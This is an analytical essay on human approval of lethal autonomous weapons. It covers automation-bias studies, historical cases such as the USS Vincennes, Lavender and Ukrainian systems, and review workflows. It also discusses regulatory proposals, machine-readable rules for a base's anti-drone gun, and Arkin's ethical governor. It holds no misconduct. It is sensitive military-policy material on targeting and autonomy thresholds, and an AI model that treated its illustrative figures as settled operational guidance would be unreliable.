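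In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the civilians in 9.0%. For trials where the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

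The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that testing was complete. This is sensible, but it makes the reviewer dependent on an honest description. If the supplier of the base's classifier overstates how well it was tested, a guard who reasons like the cadets will trust the classifier too much.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust of the AI was far more common than excessive trust. The 45% figure looks too high. They counted advice as rejected if the participant did not switch answers, and their 516 cadet trials roughly equal the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. The rejections therefore appear to include cases where a cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed.

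The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, but the study cannot show that military training caused it. The civilians answered three years earlier, before AI chatbots became common. The cadets were also better at the task. They answered 77% correctly in the practice rounds, while the civilians answered 52% correctly, barely better than guessing between two answers. The study's statistical model adjusts for practice scores, age and sex, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who enter West Point.

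Neither survey can show how people behave in combat. Participants were not tired or afraid, and nobody died if they answered wrongly. They saw ten aircraft in a few minutes, whereas the guard watches a screen for months. They also had to answer before they saw any advice, whereas the guard sees the label first. The advice was wrong about half the time, but a system good enough to deploy would be right far more often. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so the surveys probably understate how often these errors would occur. Neither survey measured errors of omission, such as the guard failing to notice a drone that the software has discarded as a bird.

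### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. People made the decision to fire. According to Cummings, the accident investigation found nothing wrong with the ship's hardware or software. The controllers believed the airliner was descending towards them, but it was climbing away.

Accounts differ on why they believed this. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. To work it out, the controllers had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads, while fighting. On Kahn and colleagues' reading, the crew trusted the machine too little. They say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

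If the display was at fault, a small arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have saved it. If the crew dismissed a correct identification, they needed better training or more reason to trust the system. Either way, the shootdown happened even though the crew had full authority to hold fire and the ship had accurate data.

### The dispute over Lavender

The public evidence on Lavender is much weaker, because it comes from press reports and official statements. Lavender is an Israeli system that searches data on suspected militants in Gaza and helps generate target recommendations. Early reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. The Israeli army denies that it uses AI to identify people as militants, and describes the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

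Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a December 2024 *Washington Post* article by Elizabeth Dwoskin and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, nevertheless treats rubber-stamping in Gaza as already observed. The allegation remains unproven, but the army's denial does not settle it, since analysts can approve a database's output as carelessly as an AI's.

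The disagreement is partly about the stage at which people exercised their judgement. If Dwoskin's account is right, commanders made the important decision before any operator saw a name, when they chose how confident the system had to be. A lower threshold sends more wrong names to the operators, however much time they have. Logs of how long operators spent on each name, what they could see and how many names they rejected would show whether their review added anything.

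### Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use human approval for some tasks and have dropped it for others. The Cipher Brief reports that their Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets and decide which ones justify using scarce ammunition. The software does not fire weapons, and Ukrainian officials say it is meant to filter information for people, not to replace their judgement.

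Reviewing 12,000 items at 20 seconds each takes 67 hours, which two people could do in a working week. At ten minutes each, it takes 2,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 50 people. The article does not say how many reviewers Ukraine has or how long they take, so its warning that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" what they cannot re-evaluate is plausible but not a finding. Staff shortages make the risk more plausible. The article puts Ukrainian front-line units at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength and mentions a brigade that reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week.

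The Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, is designed to find and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance. It offers no casualty figures. The argument is strongest when almost everything in the air is hostile, as in a night attack by dozens of drones, and weaker at a supply base, where on most days a drone overhead belongs to a farmer or to the base's own troops.

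### Changing the console and the workflow

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. The group cites research on situational awareness, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It concludes that people can grasp almost nothing about a situation in less than about three seconds, and that extra time helps up to about seven seconds. It is uncertain how well results about drivers apply to weapons. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

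The exemption would probably cover the base's gun, even though the guard is the kind of operator who runs out of time. Without the exemption, a five-second delay would let a drone fly another 150 metres. The group accepts that a delay is not enough without training, a suitable interface and a command culture in which people are expected to question the machine. A delay helps stop the guard from pressing the button by reflex when the alert sounds, but it provides no new information to check.

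Showing the evidence before the recommendation deals with that problem more directly. The guard would see the camera picture, the flight path and the list of announced flights, enter "hostile", "harmless" or "unsure", and only then see the software's label. If the two disagreed, he would know to look again. Cummings and Guerlain report that Sarter and Schroeder studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft and found that correct advice improved their decisions, but wrong advice left them worse off than no advice. Sarter and Schroeder recommend displays that present information rather than instructions, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The drawback is that this method is slower, and speed was the one clear benefit of the Tomahawk recommendation. The guard might manage both steps with a single drone in view, but probably not with three.

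Adding explanations to the screen can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that favours designs that make people verify the output for themselves.

A second reviewer can greatly reduce errors if the two work independently. If each catches 80% of errors, the 10% error rate falls to 0.4%, compared with 2% for one reviewer. But reviewers are rarely independent, since both usually see the same picture and label, and each may rely on the other to be careful. Cummings points to research on "social loafing", the tendency to feel less responsible for a task in a group, and recommends involving as few people as possible. If sharing the job lowers each reviewer's catch rate to 50%, the pair leaves 2.5% of items wrong, slightly more than one reviewer working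 at 80%. A second reviewer is more useful with a different source of information, such as a soldier on the perimeter who can see the drone. Skitka and colleagues also found that people in a flight simulator made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to justify their decisions, so requiring one guard to explain each shot may be a better safeguard than having two guards approve it without explanation.

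Limiting how many approvals each person handles leaves time for careful review. For example, a commander can order that no analyst approve more than six targets an hour. This can work for fixed targets, because they can wait, but the order will come under pressure when the list grows. Kahn and colleagues describe a US Army corps that used Maven to match, with 20 people, the targeting performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. An army that has made such a saving in staff will not want to reverse it. A cap does not work in air defence, because the enemy decides how many drones to send.

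The remaining option is to send doubtful cases to someone with more time or authority and let the rest through quickly. Wei and Shu want ambiguous or high-consequence cases to go automatically to a higher level of review. Suppose that 1,000 items contain 100 errors, and that the software marks 200 items as doubtful, including 60 of the 100 with errors. As before, reviewers catch 80% of errors when they spend ten minutes on an item and 20% when they spend 20 seconds.

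| Method of review | Hours of work | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds for every item | 5.6 | 80 |
| Ten minutes for the 200 doubtful items, 20 seconds for the others | 37.8 | 44 |
| Ten minutes for every item | 166.7 | 20 |

Routing removes more than half the errors for less than a quarter of the work of full review. Most of the 44 remaining errors are in cases the software classified with high confidence. This is a serious weakness because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses, machine-learning systems can be wrong with high confidence when conditions differ from their training data. Software trained without examples of crop-spraying drones may not mark one as doubtful. Routing should therefore also depend on facts that don't come from the classifier, such as whether there is traffic on the road or whether the farmer has announced a flight, and reviewers should examine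 a random sample of the high-confidence cases at length.

### The comparison with unaided people

Defenders of these systems fairly reply that people also make many mistakes without them. A tired guard with binoculars will sometimes mistake a friendly drone for a hostile one, and the civilians in the aircraft survey were close to guessing even with no time limit in practice. Evidence that people over-trust a machine therefore does not show that they would do better alone.

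Whether an aid helps depends on how often it is right. Suppose a guard working alone identifies 80% of drones correctly, correct advice raises this to 95%, and wrong advice lowers it to 50%. The aid then improves his overall accuracy if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. Most systems an army would buy should exceed that, at least in the conditions where they were developed. If the season or the enemy's tactics change, the aid's accuracy may fall below two-thirds, and the guard may not notice.

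An average also hides which mistakes people make. If the aid helps the guard stop more attacks but leads him to fire more often at harmless drones above a busy road, his overall score can rise while the danger to civilians grows. A useful comparison would count missed attacks and shots at harmless drones separately. It would test the guard alone, the software alone and the two together on the same approaches, using drones whose identity the organisers know. Harmless drones would have to be as common as they are at the base, and the guard would need to see hundreds of correct labels before the first wrong one. If the software alone did as well as the pair on both counts, the guard's approval would add only delay. If the pair did better, the size of the gain would show how much delay his approval justifies.

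## Choosing which decisions may be automated

Suppose such a test showed that the guard's approval prevents many wrong shots in daylight but almost none when several drones attack at night. The base commander would then have a reason to require approval by day and drop it during a night attack. Before making this a rule, people have to agree on criteria for judging which automation rules are acceptable. One criterion might be that the gun may fire by itself only where civilians are very unlikely to be underneath. The commander would then have grounds to reject a rule allowing the gun to fire by itself at night if a late bus uses the road.

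### Who draws up the criteria

The commander, military lawyer, engineers and guards at the base each know something the others don't. The commander knows what the base must not lose and is accountable for the result. The lawyer can rule out options that the law forbids. The engineers know what the radar and camera can detect and when the classifier has failed. The guards know what happens on the site, for instance that the farmer often flies without announcing it. Any of them working alone tends to get the others' subjects wrong. For example, a lawyer may write a condition about pedestrians that no sensor at the base can check, and an engineer may call a 2% error rate small without knowing that most of the errors occur above the road.

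The discussion goes better if it starts from situations rather than equipment. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) announces a compendium of scenarios from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that places autonomous weapons in realistic operations and examines where complying with the law becomes difficult. The team at the base can do the same on a small scale by listing who might fly what, when and from which direction, and asking what would happen if the gun fired wrongly or failed to fire. It can then change one fact at a time, for example by adding a bus or rain, and leave out any that don't change the answer.

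The team should produce a table of situations and permitted responses, and set operating limits on where, when, for how long, against what and how often the system may act by itself. The team should also record its reasons and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

### What they weigh

The first consideration is the kind of target, because some objects are much easier to judge in advance than others. The ICRC separates military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that become objectives only through their use, purpose or location. In its example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while but has returned to ordinary service by the time the weapon strikes, so a rule that was correct when it was set would destroy a civilian bus. Small drones are hard to judge in advance because an attacker and a farmer may fly the same model. Purpose-built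 attack drones are better candidates for automation.

In deciding whether a weapon may attack without human approval, the likelihood of civilians nearby can matter more than the weapon's sophistication. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes the CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that entered service in 1979. It released a torpedo when its sonar recognised a hostile submarine, without anyone approving the attack. Work thinks the risk of a wrong attack was extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects in the deep water, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

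The usual argument for the automatic modes of air-defence weapons such as the Phalanx is that people have too little time to decide. Work adds a case from ground attack, in which one dispenser releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles and each picks its own vehicle within seconds. Requiring approval for each munition would take 40 operators. That is a good argument against approving each shot, but in his example a person has already chosen the group of vehicles, whereas nobody at the base has made a similar choice when a drone appears. A lack of time for a person to decide is also no evidence that the machine will decide well, so the other criteria have to determine whether the system should act or hold when there is no time to ask.

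Firing the gun is almost the only thing the system does that can't be undone. If the object proves to be a bird, the system can turn the camera back, silence the alarm and move the gun off the target in seconds. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, write that lethal autonomous weapons are perhaps the greatest concern about military AI because their effects are irreversible. Automating the reversible steps also gives the guard more time to decide whether to fire. If the gun aims itself as soon as the radar finds something, the guard can spend those seconds looking at the picture.

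A system that is predictable in one setting may not be in another, so a good record elsewhere is not enough. The United States developed the LOCAAS, a small munition, to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they worried that the risk of a mistaken attack grew with the size of the search area and the length of the mission.

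A calculation for the base shows why area and time matter so much. Suppose the classifier labels one harmless drone in 200 as hostile. If five harmless drones a day fly within range and the gun is always in automatic mode, it fires at one of them about every 40 days. If automatic mode is on only from midnight to four, when one harmless drone a week appears, a wrong shot comes about once in four years. The software is equally inaccurate in both cases, but it gets fewer chances to be wrong. (If it makes more mistakes in the dark, the gain is smaller.)

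Some systems also change after people have assessed them. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that battle-management software made of many interacting parts can behave in ways nobody programmed, and so produce unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting. In a network, as Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!, the sensor that finds a target, the software that validates it and the weapon that attacks it may differ from one engagement to the next. Evidence about the base's own radar and gun would not cover an engagement in which the gun takes its data from a neighbouring unit.

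Human approval depends on a working communications link, so the team has to choose what the gun does when its link to the guard fails. An enemy who cuts the cable removes the guard from the decision if the gun is set to act alone, or disables the base's gun if it is set to hold fire. A data link could have let the LOCAAS munition request further instructions, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

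The last consideration is the harm done by not acting. Stumborg and colleagues include a group of questions called "necessity of autonomy", which requires the military advantage, including any reduction in harm to bystanders, to be worth the added risk. Work argues that requiring live supervision in every case could push commanders towards less precise weapons. He also cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those misidentifications. This is a serious warning about human judgement, but it does not show that software would have made fewer mistakes, because people may also have made most of the correct identifications.

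### Bans, limits and questions

Two teams could weigh all of this honestly and reach opposite answers, so outside bodies try to settle some of the questions for them. These bodies differ in how much they would leave to the commander.

The ICRC wants states to prohibit some autonomous weapons outright rather than leave their use to commanders. In its August 2026 paper, it asked states to keep the draft's prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also proposed a new ban on weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The weapon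 might detect a soldier by shape and body heat, which stay the same when he surrenders.

Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but was willing to leave it to later negotiations. The ICRC called for both prohibitions again in November (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

A ban on targeting people would still allow the base's gun, because drones trigger it, even though its rounds could kill a cyclist. The ICRC also proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, which would affect the base much more. A hobby drone with a grenade taped underneath is a military objective only because of how someone is using it, so on a strict reading the gun could not attack it unless a person chose it first. For a commander who expects mostly converted hobby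 drones, that removes much of the reason for buying the system. Converted hobby drones are also the ones the software is most likely to confuse with the farmer's.

The United Nations draft of December 2025 relied more on limits. In it, the GGE on LAWS wanted states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously, so that those responsible could anticipate and control its effects. States would choose the figures, so limits of six and 6,000 engagements would both satisfy the wording, although the second might not keep the effects under control. Other provisions called for a defined perimeter, use only against "military objects", and a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it disables itself. The "and/or" means that a weapon with no radio link could still comply if it could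 disable itself.

Not all of these limits lasted until September 2026. The ICRC pointed out in August that the July draft no longer contained the restriction to military objectives. States probably did not restore it in the final week of talks, when most changes weakened the text. The limit on a system changing its own mission parameters also seems to be missing.

The limits on target type, duration and area are more likely to have survived. They predate the December draft. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the group's 2023 report as asking states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. On 3 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair described one of the measures on human control as essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarifications. This suggests that the measure included these limits.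 The limit on the number of engagements is more doubtful because it does not appear in Digital Watch's summary. The talks then continued for another day and a half, and last-minute changes may have affected all of these limits. Since the text isn't binding, even a limit that survived in full is only advice to the base commander.

In a study under a US Navy contract, Stumborg and colleagues at the research organisation CNA took another approach. They collected 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents by both supporters and opponents of autonomy in weapons, then sorted the questions into 13 groups. Several groups match the criteria above, including the presence of protected people and objects, command and control, and the duration and extent of a mission. Others cover matters that a commander under pressure could easily forget, such as who is legally accountable at each moment and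 whether logs record what the system did.

A buyer can turn each question into a contract requirement using the word "shall". For example, "Can the system detect vehicles on the road at night?" might become "The system shall detect a moving lorry at 300 metres in darkness", which a supplier can clearly pass or fail. Commanders can use the same questions as a checklist before an operation, but they would need a shorter version, because the full list would take more than nine hours at a minute per question.

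The list is more useful for finding risks than for deciding which are too great. Its stated purpose is to help people identify risks and then "either mitigate or accept" them. A commander could answer every question, get 200 unfavourable answers, accept all the risks and still have followed the method. The ICRC's bans are cruder, but commanders cannot waive them.

Work would leave the most to the commander. One of his seven principles, the furthest from the ICRC's position, makes supervision during an engagement optional. He considers the standard of appropriate human judgement met if an attack follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Whether someone then watches or approves depends on the time and space involved. Whoever authorises the weapon must still have enough information about its performance, the intended target and any civilians in the area,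 and the weapon must stay within authorised legal, spatial and time bounds. Work and the ICRC both want people to understand and bound an attack before anyone activates the weapon. They disagree about whether any kind of target should be off limits to a weapon that chooses for itself, and about whether a military alone should set the bounds on an attack.

### Five situations at the base

The table applies the criteria to the base. "Acts" means the gun fires without approval, "asks" means it waits for the guard's approval, and "holds" means it neither fires nor asks. In every situation the system may track the drone, sound the alarm and aim, because it can reverse those steps.

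| Situation | System | Deciding criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One purpose-built attack drone approaches at night over the empty field, away from the road | Asks | Time available | The guard has about 20 seconds for a single drone |
| Six of these drones approach together, at the same hour and over the same field | Acts, for at most six engagements | Time available | The guard would have about three seconds for each |
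| A common commercial drone flies slowly over the field at noon | Asks | Kind of target | The farmer, a hobbyist or an attacker could be flying it |
| An attack drone approaches across the road with a bus beneath it | Holds | Civilians nearby | Stray rounds and wreckage could hit the bus |
| The cable to the guard's console fails as one attack drone approaches at night over the field | Holds | Communications | Nobody can answer a request for approval |

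The six-drone case differs from the one-drone case only in the number of drones. The gun may act against six because the guard can no longer check them and there is no other reason to forbid it. The drones have no civilian use, and nobody is in the field. The permission carries all four of the December draft's limits. It covers one type of target, from midnight to four, over one field, for six engagements. It also assumes clear weather and lapses in fog, because the camera can't detect the drones and the team has no evidence of how the classifier performs on radar alone.

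After the sixth engagement, the system returns the decision to the guard, a step known as hand-back. If a seventh drone is close behind, the guard may have only two seconds to decide. A limit of 12 engagements would protect the base better against a large attack, but it would also allow 12 wrong shots if the classifier had mistaken something harmless for a swarm. The criteria don't determine the right limit, so the commander has to choose one and explain why.

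The commercial drone at noon is an easier case than it looks, because at ten metres a second it needs two and a half minutes to cover 1.5 kilometres, which is long enough to telephone the farmer. The failed cable is harder because holding fire could lose the base its fuel. But the commander has already decided that a single drone needs a person's approval, and a broken cable doesn't make the classifier more reliable. A soldier posted at the gun could fire it by hand, so the whole arrangement depends on having a soldier there.

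### When the criteria conflict

When the drone is above the bus, the kind of target and the harm of not acting both favour firing, while the civilians on the road count against it. Scoring each criterion and taking the average could let the gun fire despite the danger to those civilians. Suppose the gun may act when the average is above six out of ten. This situation might score ten each for kind of target, shortage of time and harm of not acting, eight each for predictability and communications, and zero each for reversibility and civilians. The average is 6.6, so the gun would fire even though the bus below is full of passengers.

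It is better to treat the most serious criteria as conditions that must each be met, so that a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another. Legal prohibitions come first, then the commander's own prohibitions. The question of whether a person has time to decide arises only for situations that pass both.

A rule that always holds will sometimes sacrifice the fuel where a careful person would not, because the law might permit the shot if the danger to the bus were small and the fuel store would otherwise burn. An enemy who learns of the rule will also fly in over the road. The team can reduce the conflict by changing the site. A barrier that stops traffic whenever the software reports a hostile drone would keep most vehicles out from under the gun, and closing the road by mistake does little harm. Ten closures a day might be tolerable, but one for each of the radar's 200 daily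 detections would not be. Where the conflict remains, the commander should choose between the two harms before the attack, with the lawyer present.

### Criteria that exclude nothing

A criterion can sound strict and still exclude nothing. Work's standard of appropriate human judgement depends on a direct tie to a deliberate human decision, but a commander who switches on an automated gun in March could claim that tie for a shot in June. Work's limits on time and space are meant to prevent this, but he gives no figures for them. The United Nations text has the same weakness. In September the chair replaced words such as "substantially" with "material" because he found the old terms ambiguous, but it is no easier to say whether a gun that widens its own arc of fire from 90 to 95 degrees has made a material change.

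Agreement among 128 states requires some vagueness, and a text that covers every weapon from mines to missiles can hardly specify distances in metres. A base can be more exact. The team should name at least one realistic situation that each criterion would rule out. If "civilians are unlikely to be nearby" rules out nothing on the list, the team has to make it more specific, perhaps by changing it to "no vehicle within 150 metres of the line of fire". The figure may be wrong, but people can debate it and test it.

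### Criteria written by those who want the weapon

The people who know a system best usually want it to go into service. The supplier wants the sale, the commander wants protection from drones, and the Navy paid for CNA's questions. Part of Work's defense of the military's record is the LOCAAS, which the Pentagon developed and then declined to field. This is evidence of restraint, but it is a single case, and the cost and vulnerability of a data link contributed to that decision. The Pentagon's special review for autonomous weapons had provided less evidence by 2021, when Stumborg and colleagues wrote. In the nine years since the Pentagon created it, nobody had put forward a weapon that needed it, so there had been none to reject.

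It is better to limit what these people can decide alone than to exclude them, because criteria set without them would not reflect how the equipment works. The team can fix its criteria before the supplier demonstrates the system, so that nobody adjusts them to suit the results. A lawyer who does not report to the base commander can hold a veto. The team can also ask people who use the road which risks it has overlooked. CNA recommended making its list of questions public as far as possible. A base could likewise publish its criteria but keep the exact thresholds secret, because they would help an attacker.

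Pressure to loosen the criteria continues after the gun is in service. The ICRC (2026) warns in a position paper that armed forces have recently been loosening the constraints on where and against what they use autonomous weapons. At the base, this could happen in small steps. After one drone gets through at five in the morning, the commander might extend automatic mode until six, and a month later until eight, when the first school bus passes. If each extension expires after 30 days unless the commander signs a new one with reasons, someone at least has to check again whether automatic mode overlaps with the bus timetable.

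## Turning law and orders into machine-readable rules

The team wrote its table of five situations for people to read, not for software. A guard who reads that the gun may act when six attack drones approach "together" knows roughly what the commander wants, but an engineer has to ask how close together the drones must fly, how the software would detect this, and what the gun should do if only five approach.

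The team therefore restates each legal duty or order as a plain condition, finds a quantity that a sensor or clock can measure, and writes a rule that also covers missing readings. The table shows this for four of the base's conditions, with invented figures.

| Duty or order | Plain condition | What the equipment reports | Default if the reading is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take feasible precautions to spare civilians (law) | Nobody is near the line of fire | The heat camera finds no person or vehicle within 150 metres of it | Someone may be there |
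| Attack only military objectives (law) | The object is a purpose-built attack drone | The classifier is at least 95% confident | The type is unknown |
| Fire without approval only when the guard can't keep up (order) | The drones arrive in a large group | The radar tracks at least five within 300 metres of one another | Each drone is on its own |
| Fire without approval only at night (order) | It is between midnight and four | The base clock | It is daytime |

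Turning a legal duty into a machine-readable rule loses some of its meaning. What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, but the heat camera can detect only whether something warm is within 150 metres, and a bus that broke down hours ago may no longer be warm. The 150-metre figure also looks more scientific than it is, because the commander chose it after an argument. The team should record the legal duty beside the number. Otherwise, an engineer who later finds 150 metres inconvenient may change it to 50 without knowing that it protects cyclists.

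Translation also exposes decisions that nobody has made. The team's table covered one drone and six drones but nothing in between. If the commander decides that the guard needs at least five seconds for each drone, and the guard has 20 seconds, he can handle four, so the permission to fire without him starts at five drones.

Commanders already write many of their orders in a form suited to machine-readable rules. Vestner (2021) suggests in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* that rules of engagement could give a system a geographical zone, a list of permitted tasks, time checks, and targets it may and may not engage, and could require it to flag anything unexpected. The rules can also restrict the operator. At the base, they might let the guard approve shots over the field but require him to call the commander about any shot across the road.

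### The permission rule

The gun may fire by itself only if no prohibition applies and at least one authorisation does. If a prohibition applies, the gun holds fire. In all other cases, it holds fire and prompts the guard for a decision, and it continues to hold fire if he doesn't answer.

The base has one authorisation so far. The gun may fire without approval between midnight and four if the weather is clear, the target is a purpose-built attack drone in a group of at least five, the target is over the empty field, and the gun has made fewer than six engagements that night. Under the base's two prohibitions, the gun must not fire if a person or vehicle is within 150 metres of the line of fire, or if the drone matches a flight announced to the base.

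Let *d* be a drone, *t* a time, and *n* the number of engagements since midnight. The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

A(d, t) = Night ∧ Clear ∧ AttackType ∧ Group ∧ Field ∧ (n < 6)

P(d, t) = PersonNear ∨ Announced

The gun acts if A is true and P is false. It holds if P is true. Otherwise it holds fire and asks.

Every condition can be true, false or unknown. A is false if any of its conditions is false, and P is true if any of its conditions is true. If neither rule applies and a reading is missing, the result is unknown and the gun prompts a human for a decision. The rule gives the answer the team wanted in all five situations, including the broken cable, where the gun sends the prompt but nobody can reply.

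Suppose six attack drones cross the field at half past one on a clear night. The classifier is 98% confident about each, the heat camera detects nobody, no one has announced a flight, and the gun has not fired since midnight. A is true and P is false, so the gun fires at the first drone.

The next night six more drones arrive, and the heat camera picks up a warm shape at the edge of the field, somewhere between 130 and 170 metres from the line of fire. It could be a deer or a cyclist. PersonNear is unknown, which makes P unknown, so the gun holds fire and prompts the guard for a decision. He has about three seconds for each drone. If he can't tell whether the shape is a deer or a cyclist in that time, the drones get through. The commander may dislike that result, but he can see which default produced it and change that default openly. If the software allowed only true or false, a programmer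 would have had to choose for him how to treat the unknown case.

A programmer can easily make that choice by accident. For example, a program might list the people the camera has found and treat an empty list as "nobody there", even though the list is also empty when the camera is switched off.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design of this kind came from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received three years of funding, according to Communications of the ACM. From 2007, he and his students described a software architecture meant to keep armed robots within the laws of war and their rules of engagement. Its central part is the "ethical governor", named after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast. The governor checks every lethal action the software proposes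 before the robot's controls can carry it out.

Arkin's team stored each rule as a record containing its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin in the law or the mission's orders, a plain-English description, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical condition. One prohibition, for example, applies if the system has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The rules that encode the law stay in a long-term store, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement for one mission go into a short-term store.

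When the robot proposes an attack, the governor first turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone". The sensor data must include how certain the target's identification is, and people set the minimum certainty before the mission. The governor then checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any applies. Next it looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and blocks the attack if it finds none. This is stricter than the base's rule, under which an authorisation lets the gun fire without requiring it to.

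An attack that passes both checks goes to a third, which is supposed to handle proportionality. People rate the military necessity of the target from 1 to 5, and a table sets how much collateral damage each rating allows. A rating of 1 allows none, 2 allows low damage, 3 and 4 allow medium, and 5 allows high. The governor then searches for a combination of weapon and release point that stays within that limit.

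The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft carrying four missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The software that proposed attacks was set to strike every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In a second scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

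These runs show that software can apply encoded prohibitions before an attack and report which one stopped it, but not that the prohibitions express the law. The cemetery rule's description forbids attacks on cultural property, while its logical condition forbids attacks on anything near cultural property, a different and in this case more cautious rule. The protection also depends on the map, because a prohibition blocks an attack only when its condition is true. A cemetery that nobody had marked would apparently not have stopped the attack.

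The treatment of proportionality is much less convincing. Arkin's team described the necessity of targets in the same mission area as relatively low in one passage and moderate in another. On a five-point scale, that change of wording could move a target from 2 to 3 and raise the permitted damage from low to medium. The search also tries the most effective weapon first and moves to a less effective one only if the expected harm is too great or a prohibition applies. In the team's figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy and the missile 20%, but the missile endangered civilians over a far smaller area. Preferring the bomb may be defensible, but it is a moral choice built into the search order. The team stressed that its figures were hypothetical, and a real armed force would have to defend its own.

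The whole design depends on robots being able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of war, an assumption that Arkin's team stated plainly. The robots could do this in the simulator. One of Arkin's arguments holds even if the assumption is wrong. A robot has no need to plead self-defence, because its designers can rank civilian lives above its survival, while a frightened soldier can't easily rank them above his own. But this ranking protects civilians only from shots fired to save the robot, and the base's gun is there to protect fuel and the soldiers who sleep beside it.

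Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when the Defense Department intended to use Arkin's system, if ever.

### Mission orders that software can check

A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School started from the orders people give before a mission, instead of filtering a robot's proposals during it. The group was sceptical of artificial intelligence that reasons about ethics. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) argue that only trained people have the moral capacity and legal responsibility to direct lethal force, so commanders must be able to understand exactly what they have told a robot to do.

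The group reached this view partly through its work on two underwater vehicles, neither of which carried ethical constraints. The first, Phoenix, ran in the 1990s, and its mission control used a form of logic rich enough to imitate a submarine commander's reasoning. The researchers could not, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, they used a much simpler scheme with a fixed number of states and checked every possible outcome.

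The later method describes a mission as a series of goals in a fixed vocabulary, the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language. Each goal can end in success, failure or an exception, such as an imminent breach of a constraint, and the order specifies what the vehicle does next in each case. In *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), an uncrewed craft launches, heads for the sailor's best known position and searches if it can't find him there. If an unexpected problem arises, the craft halts and awaits further orders, which serves the same purpose as "hold and ask" at the base.

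People then attach constraints to the goals. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues mention no-fly zones, time limits and permissions a vehicle needs before it acts. In one of the group's example missions, an underwater vehicle must stay 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.

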